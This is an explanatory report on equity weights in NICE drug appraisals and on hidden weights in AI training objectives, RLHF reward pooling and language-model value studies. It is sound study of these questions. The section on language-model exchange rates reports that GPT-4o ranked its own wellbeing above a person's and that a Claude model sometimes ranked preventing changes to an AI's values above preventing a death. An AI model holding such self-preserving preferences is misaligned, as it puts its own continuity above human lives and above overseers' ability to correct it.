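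The claim that no fixed weight should bind a decision maker is the most modest and the easiest to defend. Analysts can still calculate weights, publish them and test decisions against them. Cookson and colleagues recommend this use, but leave the choice of weight to decision makers, in consultation with the people affected. NICE's committees also keep this discretion. But a committee that is free to depart from a weight can do so carelessly, so the case for discretion depends on the committee explaining why it gave one group's health more value this year than last.

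## What have health agencies decided to do?

In 2023 a company asked NICE to judge a drug using a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) as the base case, the main set of results for the committee to use. NICE had no rule ready for this. According to NICE, a working group in 2020 had seen a possible moral case for giving extra value to treatments that reduce inequality, but had left the question of how to do so for later.

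### The exa-cel appraisals

The drug was exagamglogene autotemcel, or exa-cel, a one-time treatment that edits the genes of a patient's own blood-forming cells. NICE appraised it for two inherited blood disorders, beta-thalassaemia and sickle cell disease. In the UK, beta-thalassaemia is most common among people of Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi origin, and most people with sickle cell disease are from Black African and Caribbean groups. A transplant of donated stem cells can cure some patients, but many have no matching donor.

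The company made the DCEA its base case in the beta-thalassaemia appraisal. According to NICE's *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia in people 12 years and over*, the company divided patients by how deprived their area was and weighted each group's costs and benefits. It used an inequality aversion parameter of 11, from the first English survey by Robson and colleagues. The academics who reviewed the submission for NICE preferred 3.5, from a later British experiment. In the bowel cancer study, these values implied weights of about seven and two respectively for men in the most deprived areas.

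The committee used neither figure. NICE staff advised that the manual did not allow a numerical adjustment for health inequality and that the evidence for any particular weight was too weak. The committee instead considered the unweighted results alongside testimony from doctors and from patients, who described using up their annual leave on hospital visits. It concluded that exa-cel would probably reduce inequality and agreed to accept a higher cost per QALY than it otherwise would have, but did not publish how much higher. The reviewers had warned that exa-cel might increase inequality, because paying for it would take money from other patients' care.

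In NICE's sickle cell appraisal, *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating severe sickle cell disease*, the committee also set the aversion weights aside, but it published the cost it accepted, £30,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The normal range at the time was £20,000 to £30,000. The committee accepted the higher cost despite a concern that exa-cel would do little about the inequalities most patients face if only a few of them received it.

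Exa-cel did not get routine funding in either appraisal, because its cost per QALY was still too high under the committee's preferred assumptions. Under more optimistic assumptions, the cost was within the acceptable range, so the NHS funds the drug temporarily while the company collects more evidence.

### What the 2025 rules allow

NICE published permanent rules in May 2025. A company may submit a DCEA as supporting evidence if it can show that inequality is a significant problem among the eligible patients, but may no longer use one as its base case. NICE's manual (2022, last updated March 2026) forbids analysts from weighting costs or benefits by people's social characteristics. NICE's *Support document* (2025) extends the ban to functions such as Atkinson's.

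A NICE committee can still change the most it will pay per QALY if robust evidence shows that a drug has a substantial effect on health inequality. It can raise the limit for a drug that reduces inequality and lower it for one that increases inequality. It must explain its decision and consider the care that other patients will lose. NICE expects committees to change the limit only in exceptional cases.

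NICE has ruled out recommending a drug for some social groups and not others, because that would give them different access to treatment. Suppose a drug costs £30,000 per QALY in the poorest areas and £50,000 in the richest, because the disease is more severe where people are poor. A NICE committee can't recommend it for the poorest areas alone.

The rules also set default assumptions that can decide the result. One is that every group is equally likely to use the drug. This default can hide an important source of inequality, since unequal uptake was the main reason bowel cancer screening widened the health gap. NICE justifies it by pointing out that patients have a legal right to any drug it recommends if their doctor considers it suitable. It accepts that people may still differ in how easily they reach a doctor, and companies can model unequal uptake if they have evidence for it.

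NICE also assumes by default that the care lost to pay for the drug falls equally on all five deprivation groups. The few English studies suggest that poorer groups lose more, but they rely on strong assumptions, and the experts NICE consulted disagreed about how much to trust them. NICE therefore uses equal losses in the main analysis and requires two alternative scenarios in which poorer groups lose more.

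A hypothetical drug illustrates how much these scenarios matter. It gains 1,000 QALYs, including 220 for the most deprived fifth of the population and 180 for the least deprived fifth, and displaces 1,000 QALYs elsewhere.

| Share of the loss borne by the most and least deprived fifths | Net QALYs, most deprived | Net QALYs, least deprived |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% (NICE's main assumption) | +20 | −20 |
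| 22% and 18% (slight gradient) | 0 | 0 |
| 24% and 16% (moderate gradient) | −20 | +20 |

The drug narrows the gap, leaves it unchanged or widens it, depending on the scenario. The main assumption is also the most favourable to the company.

### Is a flexible threshold a hidden weight?

NICE rejected weights mainly because survey estimates varied widely. It thought nobody had yet established why such estimates should guide its recommendations. It worried that a weight would be hard to change once it was part of every analysis, even though new and conflicting evidence was likely to appear. It also argued that no single weight could fit every case, because committees have to consider which group is disadvantaged, what caused the disadvantage and how reliable the evidence is.

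Some of the 26 organisations and individuals who responded to NICE's consultation proposed using a temporary set of equity weights until researchers produced better estimates, as NICE had done with quality-of-life values. NICE replied in its *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) that it needs quality-of-life values to calculate a QALY but can carry out a DCEA without equity weights. It doubted that further research would produce a definitive set of weights, and did not commit to funding it.

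One respondent objected that a flexible threshold is itself an implicit weight. NICE answered that it is not comparable to a fixed weight, because committees make a different judgement each time. The weight does vary from case to case, but a committee that pays more per QALY because a drug reduces inequality is still giving those QALYs extra value. NICE tells the public much the same thing, explaining that a higher price can reflect significant health inequalities and citing the sickle cell decision. *CHE's health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation* (Centre for Health Economics, 2025), by the York researchers who developed DCEA, also describes the policy as giving disadvantaged groups additional priority without explicit equity weighting.

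NICE's approach makes the weight hard to check. The sickle cell committee did not publish the cost-per-QALY limit it would have set if the disease had raised no concerns about inequality. If that limit was £30,000, raising it to £35,000 gave each QALY a weight of 1.17. If it was £20,000, the weight was 1.75. NICE also could not publish the drug's actual cost per QALY, because the price was confidential. A committee could make its reasoning much clearer by publishing its limit before and after the adjustment, without committing itself to the same weight in later decisions.

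### Companies choose what to submit

Before finalising the rules, NICE held a workshop with 21 current and former committee members. They worried that companies would "game" the system by submitting an analysis only when it favoured their drug. Companies can still do this under the rules, because the analysis is optional and the company usually produces it.

Companies can choose what they submit, which undermines NICE's plan to move the threshold in both directions. A company whose drug narrows the gap can ask for a higher threshold, but a company whose drug widens it has no reason to tell the committee. Committees would therefore raise the threshold for some drugs and almost never lower it. Respondents to the consultation warned that adjusting the threshold in only one direction would bias decisions and increase costs for the NHS. Others opposed any reduction because it would discourage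 drug development and restrict patients' access to medicines.

NICE agreed in principle with the first group that if it gives more value to drugs that reduce inequality, it should give less to drugs that increase inequality. It is looking for ways to identify such drugs without making every company produce a full analysis. One possibility is to publish routine figures on how unevenly each disease affects rich and poor.

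Such figures would also give committees a baseline. Death rates are higher in more deprived groups for 31 of 34 common physical conditions in England, so the maker of almost any drug could claim that the people who take it are disadvantaged. NICE therefore wants committees to ask whether a drug's effect on inequality is large compared with that of other drugs.

The problem is smaller in NICE's clinical guidelines, which advise on how to treat whole conditions. NICE's own teams build the economic models for these guidelines and can run a DCEA when the data allow, whatever result they expect.

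### Two analyses in fourteen months

Companies rarely used DCEA before the rules changed. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Bhaila, Val Maranes and colleagues) examined 90 appraisals that NICE published between May 2024 and June 2025. Twenty discussed equity, and only the two exa-cel appraisals included a DCEA.

Submissions of distributional cost-effectiveness analyses (DCEAs) remained rare after May 2025. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, identifies two appraisals with published committee discussions in which companies had submitted one since then. A third was expected. For comparison, NICE recommends about 70 medicines a year.

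The first concerned pembrolizumab for advanced cervical cancer. The committee criticised the analysis because it covered a broader group of patients than the drug was meant for, explained few of its assumptions and did not test alternatives. But other evidence showed that cervical cancer is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. The committee accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and indicated that it could take this into account when setting the acceptable cost per QALY.

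The second concerned zanidatamab, for advanced bile duct cancer. The committee found that the number of eligible patients did not differ substantially between deprivation groups, and concluded that the drug would have a negligible effect on inequality. It also noted that the patient population was small.

Counting a small population against a drug is questionable. An equity weight would be the same whether a drug treats 100 people or 10,000. A committee that looks at a drug's effect on the national health gap will nearly always find little difference if the disease is rare. NICE does not expect individual recommendations to have much effect on inequality in England, most of which has causes outside health care.

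NICE considers a total of two submissions consistent with its expectations, because it designed the rules for exceptional cases and companies need time to collect data. Cost is another obstacle, especially for small companies. The reward is also uncertain, since a company can't know in advance how far a good analysis would move the threshold.

### The 2026 threshold

The sickle cell decision has become less exceptional since the threshold rose in April 2026. The normal range is now £25,000 to £35,000, so a drug with no effect on inequality can qualify at the cost per QALY that the committee allowed. To give patients with sickle cell disease the same advantage as before, a committee would have to accept more than £35,000 per QALY.

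The change also affects the DCEA calculations, because analysts use the threshold to estimate how much health is lost elsewhere. Spending £1 million displaces an estimated 50 QALYs at £20,000 per QALY, but 40 at £25,000. The estimated loss therefore falls by a fifth even if the NHS gives up the same services.

The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* also set out a limited power for ministers to set the threshold in future, despite concerns about political interference. NICE expects the higher range to add three to five medicines or new uses of medicines a year. Marshall (2026) reports an early estimate from the drug industry's trade body that 15,000 patients a year could benefit.

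### Severity does get a weight

NICE multiplies QALYs when a disease is severe enough, using a severity modifier that replaced its end-of-life rule in 2022. The modifier uses two measures of the future health that patients lose under current NHS treatment. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose compared with other people of the same age and sex. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs they would have expected without the disease. Both measures discount future health by 3.5% a year.

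| Weight on each QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 85% | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

Patients receive the higher of two weights, one based on the share of their future health they lose and the other on the number of QALYs they lose. An 80-year-old who would expect 6 more QALYs without their illness, but will get only 0.2, loses 97% of their future health and qualifies for a weight of 1.7. Their absolute loss of 5.8 QALYs would not qualify them for extra weight on its own.

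A small change in a model can move a disease across a cut-off. The sickle cell committee estimated an absolute shortfall of 12.11 QALYs, which qualified for a weight of 1.2. The reviewers' estimate of 11.53 would not have qualified for any severity weight. The company's claim of 1.7 depended on discounting future health at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%. In the beta-thalassaemia appraisal, the company's own estimate at the standard rate was 9.51, so exa-cel received no severity weight.

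The modifier can justify a drug that reduces total health. Suppose a drug costs £40,000 per QALY and qualifies for a weight of 1.7. Its weighted cost is about £23,500 per QALY, which is below the current range. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £25,000 elsewhere, each QALY from the drug displaces 1.6 others. That is a net loss of 0.6 QALYs without the weight and a net gain of 0.1 with it. NICE requires analysts to show both results, so a committee can see how much health the NHS would lose by applying the weight.

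The committee's choice of threshold matters even when the weight is published. *Examining the Relationship Between the NICE WTP Threshold and the Severity Modifier* found that committees often applied the weight to a threshold at the lower end of the normal range. A weight of 1.2 on a £20,000 threshold allows £24,000 per QALY, which a committee could have accepted at the time without any severity weight.

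NICE uses another weight for treatments of certain very rare diseases, where its usual limit is £100,000 per QALY. The weight rises from 1 to 3 as the gain per patient rises from 10 to 30 QALYs, so the limit can reach £300,000. This favours patients who have the most to gain, whereas Harris and Nord wanted to protect those who can gain less.

### Are the two policies consistent?

Several of NICE's objections to inequality weights also apply to its severity weights. In 2022, NICE decided it had enough evidence to introduce the severity modifier, but acknowledged that it needed more research on how much extra value the public places on treating severe conditions. It set the modifier's levels largely so that replacing the end-of-life rule would not change overall spending.

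Public opinion may not support the severity cut-offs NICE chose. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports a survey of 997 people in England and Wales. On average, they considered a disease severe once patients lost about 50% of their future health, and very severe at about 65%. NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%. The median weight levelled off at 1.75, close to NICE's maximum of 1.7, but respondents applied it at a much lower level of health loss. Sickle cell disease, with a proportional shortfall of 54%, would count as severe by their standard.

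NICE's own history partly supports its concern that weights are hard to change, since its end-of-life rule lasted 13 years. But NICE eventually replaced the rule, and it could review an inequality weight on a fixed date.

The argument that cases differ is stronger. Analysts can calculate severity in the same way for every disease, using the patients' age, sex and expected health. An effect on inequality depends on how they group the population and, as the invented drug showed, on who loses care elsewhere. But Round and Paulden's point about weighting losses as well as gains applies to severity too. NICE applies the severity weight without knowing how ill the patients who lose care are, yet it treats the same gap in the evidence as a serious problem when it considers inequality.

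NICE might also defend the difference by arguing that severity describes an illness, while deprivation and ethnicity describe people. That would be a good reason not to offer a drug to one social group and refuse it to another, but the separate ban on social subgroups already prevents this. An inequality weight would only help decide whether everyone with the disease gets the drug.

NICE therefore has a reasonable case for starting with deliberation, because effects on inequality are harder to estimate. Its case for ruling out weights even as a supplementary test is weaker, because little evidence supported the severity levels.

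Adjusting for both severity and health inequality can count the same disadvantage twice. The sickle cell committee gave each QALY a severity weight of 1.2 and then accepted up to £35,000 per weighted QALY, equivalent to £42,000 per ordinary QALY. EEPRU, a university research unit, is studying the overlap between severity and health inequality. It gives the example of bulevirtide, a hepatitis D drug. NICE applied a severity weight when recommending the drug, and its committee also noted that the disease disproportionately affects people of Black African background.

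### Practice in other countries

Most agencies do not weight QALYs by social group either. *Incorporating healthcare access and equity in economic evaluations*, a review of guidelines, found that the most common advice on equity was to value all QALYs equally. Some guidelines let analysts present alternatives. Canada's guidelines tell them to describe the affected groups in detail so that decision makers can consider fairness separately.

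Norway and the Netherlands both accept a higher cost per QALY for more severe diseases. Norway measures severity by absolute shortfall, the number of QALYs a patient will lose, and the Netherlands by proportional shortfall, the share of remaining QALYs lost. If a 20-year-old will lose 20 of 60 remaining QALYs and an 80-year-old will lose 5 of 6, the younger patient has the stronger claim in Norway and the older one in the Netherlands. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. The Dutch reference values have ranged from €20,000 per QALY for the least severe conditions to €80,000 for the most severe, a fourfold difference, while NICE's weights range from 1 to 1.7.

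A 2024 review cited by NICE found that, of 46 agencies' manuals, only India's recommended analysing a treatment's effect on health inequality. That manual does not explain how to do the analysis or how decision makers should weigh the result against cost-effectiveness.

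## Do AI objectives already weight some people above others?

NICE keeps inequality weights out of its calculations, but its committees still give some patients' QALYs extra value by accepting a higher cost for them. The designer of an AI system can weight people without making any such judgement, because a training objective has to combine outcomes for many people, and any rule for combining them determines how much each person counts.

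### Every error counts once

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. Developers usually train it to minimize its average error rate. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that average accuracy is a social welfare function. It treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone and gives everyone a weight of 1, much as a standard economic evaluation does with QALYs.

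Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect a disease in 900 patients from one group and 100 from another. The disease looks different in the two groups, and the model is too simple to fit both well. One adjustment would prevent 18 errors in the larger group, lowering its error rate by 2 percentage points, but cause 15 in the smaller group, raising its rate by 15 points. Training that minimises total errors would make the adjustment, because there would be three fewer errors overall. If training instead minimised the average of the two groups' error rates, each error in the smaller group would count nine times as much as one in the larger group, and training would not make the adjustment.

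Easy cases also tend to get priority. Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a scarce resource, because a model of limited complexity can't be right about everyone. If learning one common pattern would correct 50 cases and learning a rare, complicated one would correct five, the common pattern reduces average error more. Maximising QALYs favours patients who are cheap to treat for a similar reason.

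This tendency is weaker in practice than it would be if every error counted equally, because developers normally train classifiers with a penalty that grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. A few badly misjudged cases can therefore have a large influence, which makes the choice of penalty another source of unequal weights.

Average accuracy also leaves out how much a correct prediction is worth to each person. In an example from Rosenfeld and Xu, a school uses a model to choose which students get extra help with a final exam. The model predicts who will pass with help, but not how much passing would benefit each student.

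### Working backwards from decisions to weights

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, imagine a planner who shares out a limited good to maximise a weighted sum of people's wellbeing (utility). They start with a classifier's decisions and find the weights that would make those decisions optimal for this planner.

At the best allocation, a little more of the good must add the same amount to the weighted total whoever receives it. Otherwise the planner could increase the total by moving some of the good from one person to another. If wᵢ is person i's weight and mᵢ is the benefit they would get from a little more, then:

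wᵢ × mᵢ = k for everyone, so wᵢ = k ÷ mᵢ

The constant k depends on the planner's budget. Giving the good to a person who benefits little from it is justified only if that person has a high weight. The same reasoning reveals a health committee's implied weight from the drugs it approves.

A lender can't approve a fraction of a loan, so mᵢ becomes the difference between an applicant's utility with the loan and without it. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, apply the method to applicants with different incomes. If two applicants have the same score from the classifier, the planner must be indifferent between them. But an extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has more, so indifference requires a higher weight for the richer applicant.

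In an invented example, applicants in one group each earn £20,000 and those in another each earn £60,000. A loan would raise any applicant's income by £6,000, and the classifier gives the same score to one member of each group. The table shows the higher earner's implied weight under three assumptions about the value of money, with income in thousands of pounds.

| Utility | Lower earner's benefit | Higher earner's benefit | Higher earner's weight, if the lower earner's is 1 |
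|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Logarithm of income | 0.262 | 0.095 | 2.75 |
| −1 ÷ income | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 7.6 |

If the lender has one loan left and gives it to a higher earner with a slightly better score, the weights in the table are lower limits. Hu and Chen show that the implied weight rises with both an applicant's score and their income, and that the two effects multiply.

The same decision can therefore imply equal weights or weights that differ by a factor of nearly eight, depending on an assumption about utility that the lender never made. Hu and Chen's method can also produce weights that justify almost any set of decisions, including a random draw. The lender was trying to predict repayment and may have no view about whose welfare matters more.

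The weights are still useful for questioning a decision. If a lender believes that utility follows the logarithm of income, we can ask why a higher earner's welfare should count 2.75 times as much as a lower earner's. Hu and Chen also use their framework to show that a stricter parity constraint can leave both groups worse off.

### Whose preferences does RLHF reward?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them. Suppose 100 people compare a brief answer with a detailed one, and 70 choose the brief one. The standard statistical model turns this into a difference in reward:

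reward for brief answer − reward for detailed answer = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85

The difference would also be 0.85 if all 100 people slightly preferred brevity and each chose the brief answer 70% of the time. The reward model would therefore be the same for a divided population and an undecided one. It would also be the same whether the 30 people in the minority found the brief answer slightly annoying or completely useless.

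Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that a pooled reward depends on whom the developer asked, how the developer modelled their choices and which errors the training penalised most, so it is not a neutral measure of human preference. Together, these decisions amount to a voting rule, although nobody adopted them as one.

This rule can overturn a unanimous preference. Rawat sets out a proof of this by Luise Ge and others for reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. In their example, two answers are almost identical, but everybody prefers the one with slightly less of a first feature and slightly more of a second. The reward model ranks that answer lower because comparisons between other answers have given the first feature a large weight.

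In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify the rule more precisely. They prove that, under three assumptions, the finished model's average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it answered every question by picking a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. The first assumption is that everyone's preferences depend on the same features, though each person may weight them differently. The second is that people ask the finished model the same mix of questions as in training. The third is that the model gives each answer as often as the learned reward predicts people would choose it.

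A labeller's influence therefore depends on how many of the labels they supply. If 70 labellers always choose brief answers, 30 always choose detailed ones, and all complete the same number of comparisons, the random-labeller rule gives a brief answer 70% of the time. If the 70 each complete twice as many comparisons as the others, they supply 140 of every 170 labels, and the rule gives a brief answer 82% of the time. Each of them then has twice the weight of a labeller who prefers detail, only because of how the developer divided the work.

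These weights apply to people's votes, not their wellbeing. Suppose each of the 30 would gain five units of benefit from a detailed answer, while each of the 70 would gain one from a brief answer. Detailed answers would produce 150 units in total and brief answers 70, but with equal workloads the rule would still give a detailed answer only 30% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in extreme cases of this kind, copying a random labeller can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare.

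They found no case that extreme in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But among the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, pooled RLHF left some worse off than a model that chose between answers at random. Maximising total welfare also left some people worse off than the random model did, so pooling isn't the only cause.

Developers can also give the majority more influence than its share of the labels by weakening the penalty that RLHF normally includes for moving too far from the original model. Rawat gives a formula for the effect of the penalty's strength. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, a strength of 1 makes the trained model give the brief answer 70% of the time. A strength of 0.2 raises the odds to the fifth power, so the model gives the brief answer about 99% of the time.

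### An experiment with three kinds of reader

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested what happens when people's preferences conflict. They simulated three groups of 20 raters: one preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts, following their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

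The researchers first trained one reward model on all the comparisons in the training set. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort those comparisons into three groups and trained a separate reward model on each. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the choices of raters who were not in the training set.

| | One pooled model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
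| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 15.9 | 9.6 |

Every group did better with separate models. The group that did best under the pooled model gained 7.3 points, while the other two gained 27.6 and 32.8.

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate. Their experiment doesn't test this properly, because the three groups had the same number of raters. To show that influence grows with a group's size, they would have had to vary the sizes.

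The pooled model also predicted choices less accurately than a coin toss would. It failed to learn most of the preferences, so the 21-point improvement probably overstates what separation would achieve against a competent pooled model. The researchers used simple reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Their result still shows that one reward can serve people with conflicting tastes badly and unequally, even when none of the groups is a minority.

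### The value of a life in a language model's choices

The studies so far start from a training objective or a classifier's decisions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for implied weights in the choices of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option. They then used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome.

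To compare lives in different countries, they varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. They also found, using QALYs as the unit, that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

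A later post, Arctotherium's *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, cites a figure for GPT-4o that weights Nigerian lives about 20 times as heavily as American ones. The full ranking roughly favors poorer countries over richer ones, as an equity weight might. But Mazeika and colleagues treat the differences as an undesirable and unintended product of training.

These ratios depend heavily on the curve. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so halving a turns a rate of 10 into 100. When a is low, the model's choices respond little to the number of lives, so even a mild preference between countries can produce a huge exchange rate. Slejko and colleagues warned of the same insensitivity to quantity in surveys of people.

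Because the question is worded in terms of states of the world, a model's choice may also reflect other things it associates with deaths in a particular country, not only the value it places on the lives.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rates are stable. Five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean an identical order. But among outcomes about human life, the correlation between each model's two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71.

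Exchange rates changed more, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues define a rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's, not as a number of lives, so the 2.47 is not a margin of error for the ten-to-one ratio. But it suggests a rate measured in one context may not hold in another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, and in none when it was a news article.

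*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested consistency by rewriting Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and comparing each version with the same 30 alternatives. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The test is strict, since one small dip in how often the model chooses a better version counts as a failure, but the results make it hard to treat any single exchange rate as exact.

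Even a stable ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent rankings in seven models, including rankings of lives by nationality. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could recognise extra effort, since in a separate comparison they preferred texts written with an instruction to try hard over texts written without one 76.8% of the time.

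Zhou and Ackerman measured effort at writing, but a model could still favour some people when its task is to choose between them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closer to that situation by comparing how models and people would allocate a donated kidney. Their choices agreed when one patient was better on every attribute. When attributes conflicted, the models often departed from the human majority. For example, many models did not treat having dependent children as offsetting a patient's criminal record, but people were willing to do so.

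*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries, companies and public figures by how much newer models value them. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the dashboard, now provides a separate score for each way of framing the question. This is a sensible change, because a single score would hide the variation that Trhlik and colleagues found.

### Can a designer leave weights out?

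A designer who adds up outcomes for different people can't avoid weighting them. If the formula contains no weights, every case has a weight of 1, and a group's influence depends on how many cases or labels it supplies. This follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the results of experiments on language models.

The exchange rates add little to this argument. They come from a finished model's answers to hypothetical questions, and its training objective may not have rewarded those answers. They are better evidence that unequal treatment can appear without anyone choosing it.

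Equal weights may still be right, and less arbitrary than the alternatives. A designer can defend counting each person once, just as a health economist can defend counting each QALY once. But the designer has to defend what the objective actually counts, which may be labels rather than people. If some people supply twice as many labels as others, an objective that weights every label equally gives those people twice the weight.

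Designers can avoid fixed weights by keeping each group's outcomes separate, for example by publishing an error rate for each group. Someone may still have to choose between two models that each serve a different group better, but they can judge each case separately, as NICE's committees do. Training doesn't allow this case-by-case judgment, because the reward function must score every answer as the model produces it.

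## Can a fairness-weighted objective be used to train an AI system?

If an objective will weight people anyway, its designer could choose the weights deliberately, for example by training the system to maximise Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent (EDE) instead of an ordinary total. This is difficult because reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, and a welfare function that favours the worse off is not a simple sum of them.

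### Three policies for two users

Suppose a system serves two users over many steps, and each step gives both of them some reward. Assume for now that their rewards are comparable. The designer can combine them with a fixed weight, w:

reward at each step = w × user 1's reward + (1 − w) × user 2's reward

Adding up the weighted rewards over all the steps gives the same figure as adding up each user's rewards first and then weighting the totals. Averaging over chance events doesn't change this. An objective with this property is linear. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear objective turns a problem with several rewards into an ordinary problem with one.

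A fair welfare function is curved, because an extra unit of benefit counts for less if it goes to someone who already has a lot. The function's value depends on each user's total, so the designer can't score each step in isolation and add up the scores.

The choice between a linear and a curved objective affects what the system learns. Suppose it could learn any of three policies:

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | Total |
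|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Someone averse to inequality might give up two units of the total and choose C, but no fixed weight gives C the highest score. C scores 4 whatever the weight is, while A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w). C beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.6, so it can't beat both.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a company might train a system to complete as many deliveries as possible and find that service to some places gets worse. Its engineers then raise the reward for deliveries to those places, and the system starts neglecting other places. Similarly, with the three policies, the system learns A when w is just above 0.5 and B when it is just below, so adjusting the weight only changes which user gets nothing.

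On a graph of the two users' rewards, C lies below the straight line from A to B. Weng (2019) notes in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum can never select such a policy, even if no other single policy is better for everyone.

### Before or after the coin toss

The system could also toss a coin between A and B. Each user's expected reward would then be 5, more than C gives either of them. Whether the toss is better than C depends on whether the designer judges fairness before or after the coin lands.

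The coin toss wins if the designer looks at expected outcomes, because the worse-off user expects 5 under the toss and 4 under C. But the toss always leaves one user with nothing, so C wins if the designer looks at actual outcomes. Atkinson's function also favours the toss on expected outcomes, at any level of inequality aversion. On actual outcomes it favours C once epsilon is above about 0.24, which is a very mild aversion.

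Economists had a version of this argument before computer scientists did. In 1955 John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, from principles of rational choice under uncertainty. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that it can matter whether people get a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with two patients who have an equal claim to one kidney. Many people think tossing a coin is better than just giving the kidney to the first patient.

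Harsanyi's argument assumes that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however chance turns out. One patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't whether or not there is a toss, so under this assumption the toss adds nothing. Broome's reply was to include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. Getting a kidney by a fair draw is then a different outcome from getting it by favouritism, and the assumption can be kept.

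Diamond's objection supports tossing a coin over choosing A or B outright. It doesn't show that the toss is better than C, because his example involves a kidney, which can't be split, and so has no equivalent of C. Someone who values giving people a fair chance can still prefer an outcome that is fair.

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) uses expected outcomes. Quality-adjusted life expectancy is a group average, so a group in which half the people die at 40 and half at 90 counts the same as one in which everyone dies at 65, if their quality of life is the same. This simplification is sensible for comparing rich and poor areas, but an AI objective designed the same way would also ignore differences in luck within a group.

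AI researchers disagree about whether to calculate welfare before or after averaging. Fan and colleagues calculate welfare for each episode, meaning one complete run of a task, and then average the results. They want to avoid calling a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, average each user's rewards before calculating welfare. They argue that calculating welfare first can't guarantee fairness.

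An invented example supports Siddique and colleagues. Policy D always gives the two users (4, 9), while policy E gives them either (3, 9) or (9, 3), decided by a coin toss. The worse-off user in each episode gets 4 under D and 3 under E, so a designer who judges episodes separately chooses D, but misses that user 1 is worse off every time under that policy. Over 100 episodes, user 1 gets 400 under D and about 600 under E.

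Whether a fairness-weighted objective should score actual or expected outcomes depends on whether the system will make repeated decisions about the same people. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends judging actual outcomes when a single run matters most, and expected outcomes when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. Expected outcomes suit a household's shopping assistant, which can buy one person's favourite dessert this week and another's the next. Actual outcomes matter more when a coin toss decides who gets a kidney, because the patient who loses may not get another chance.

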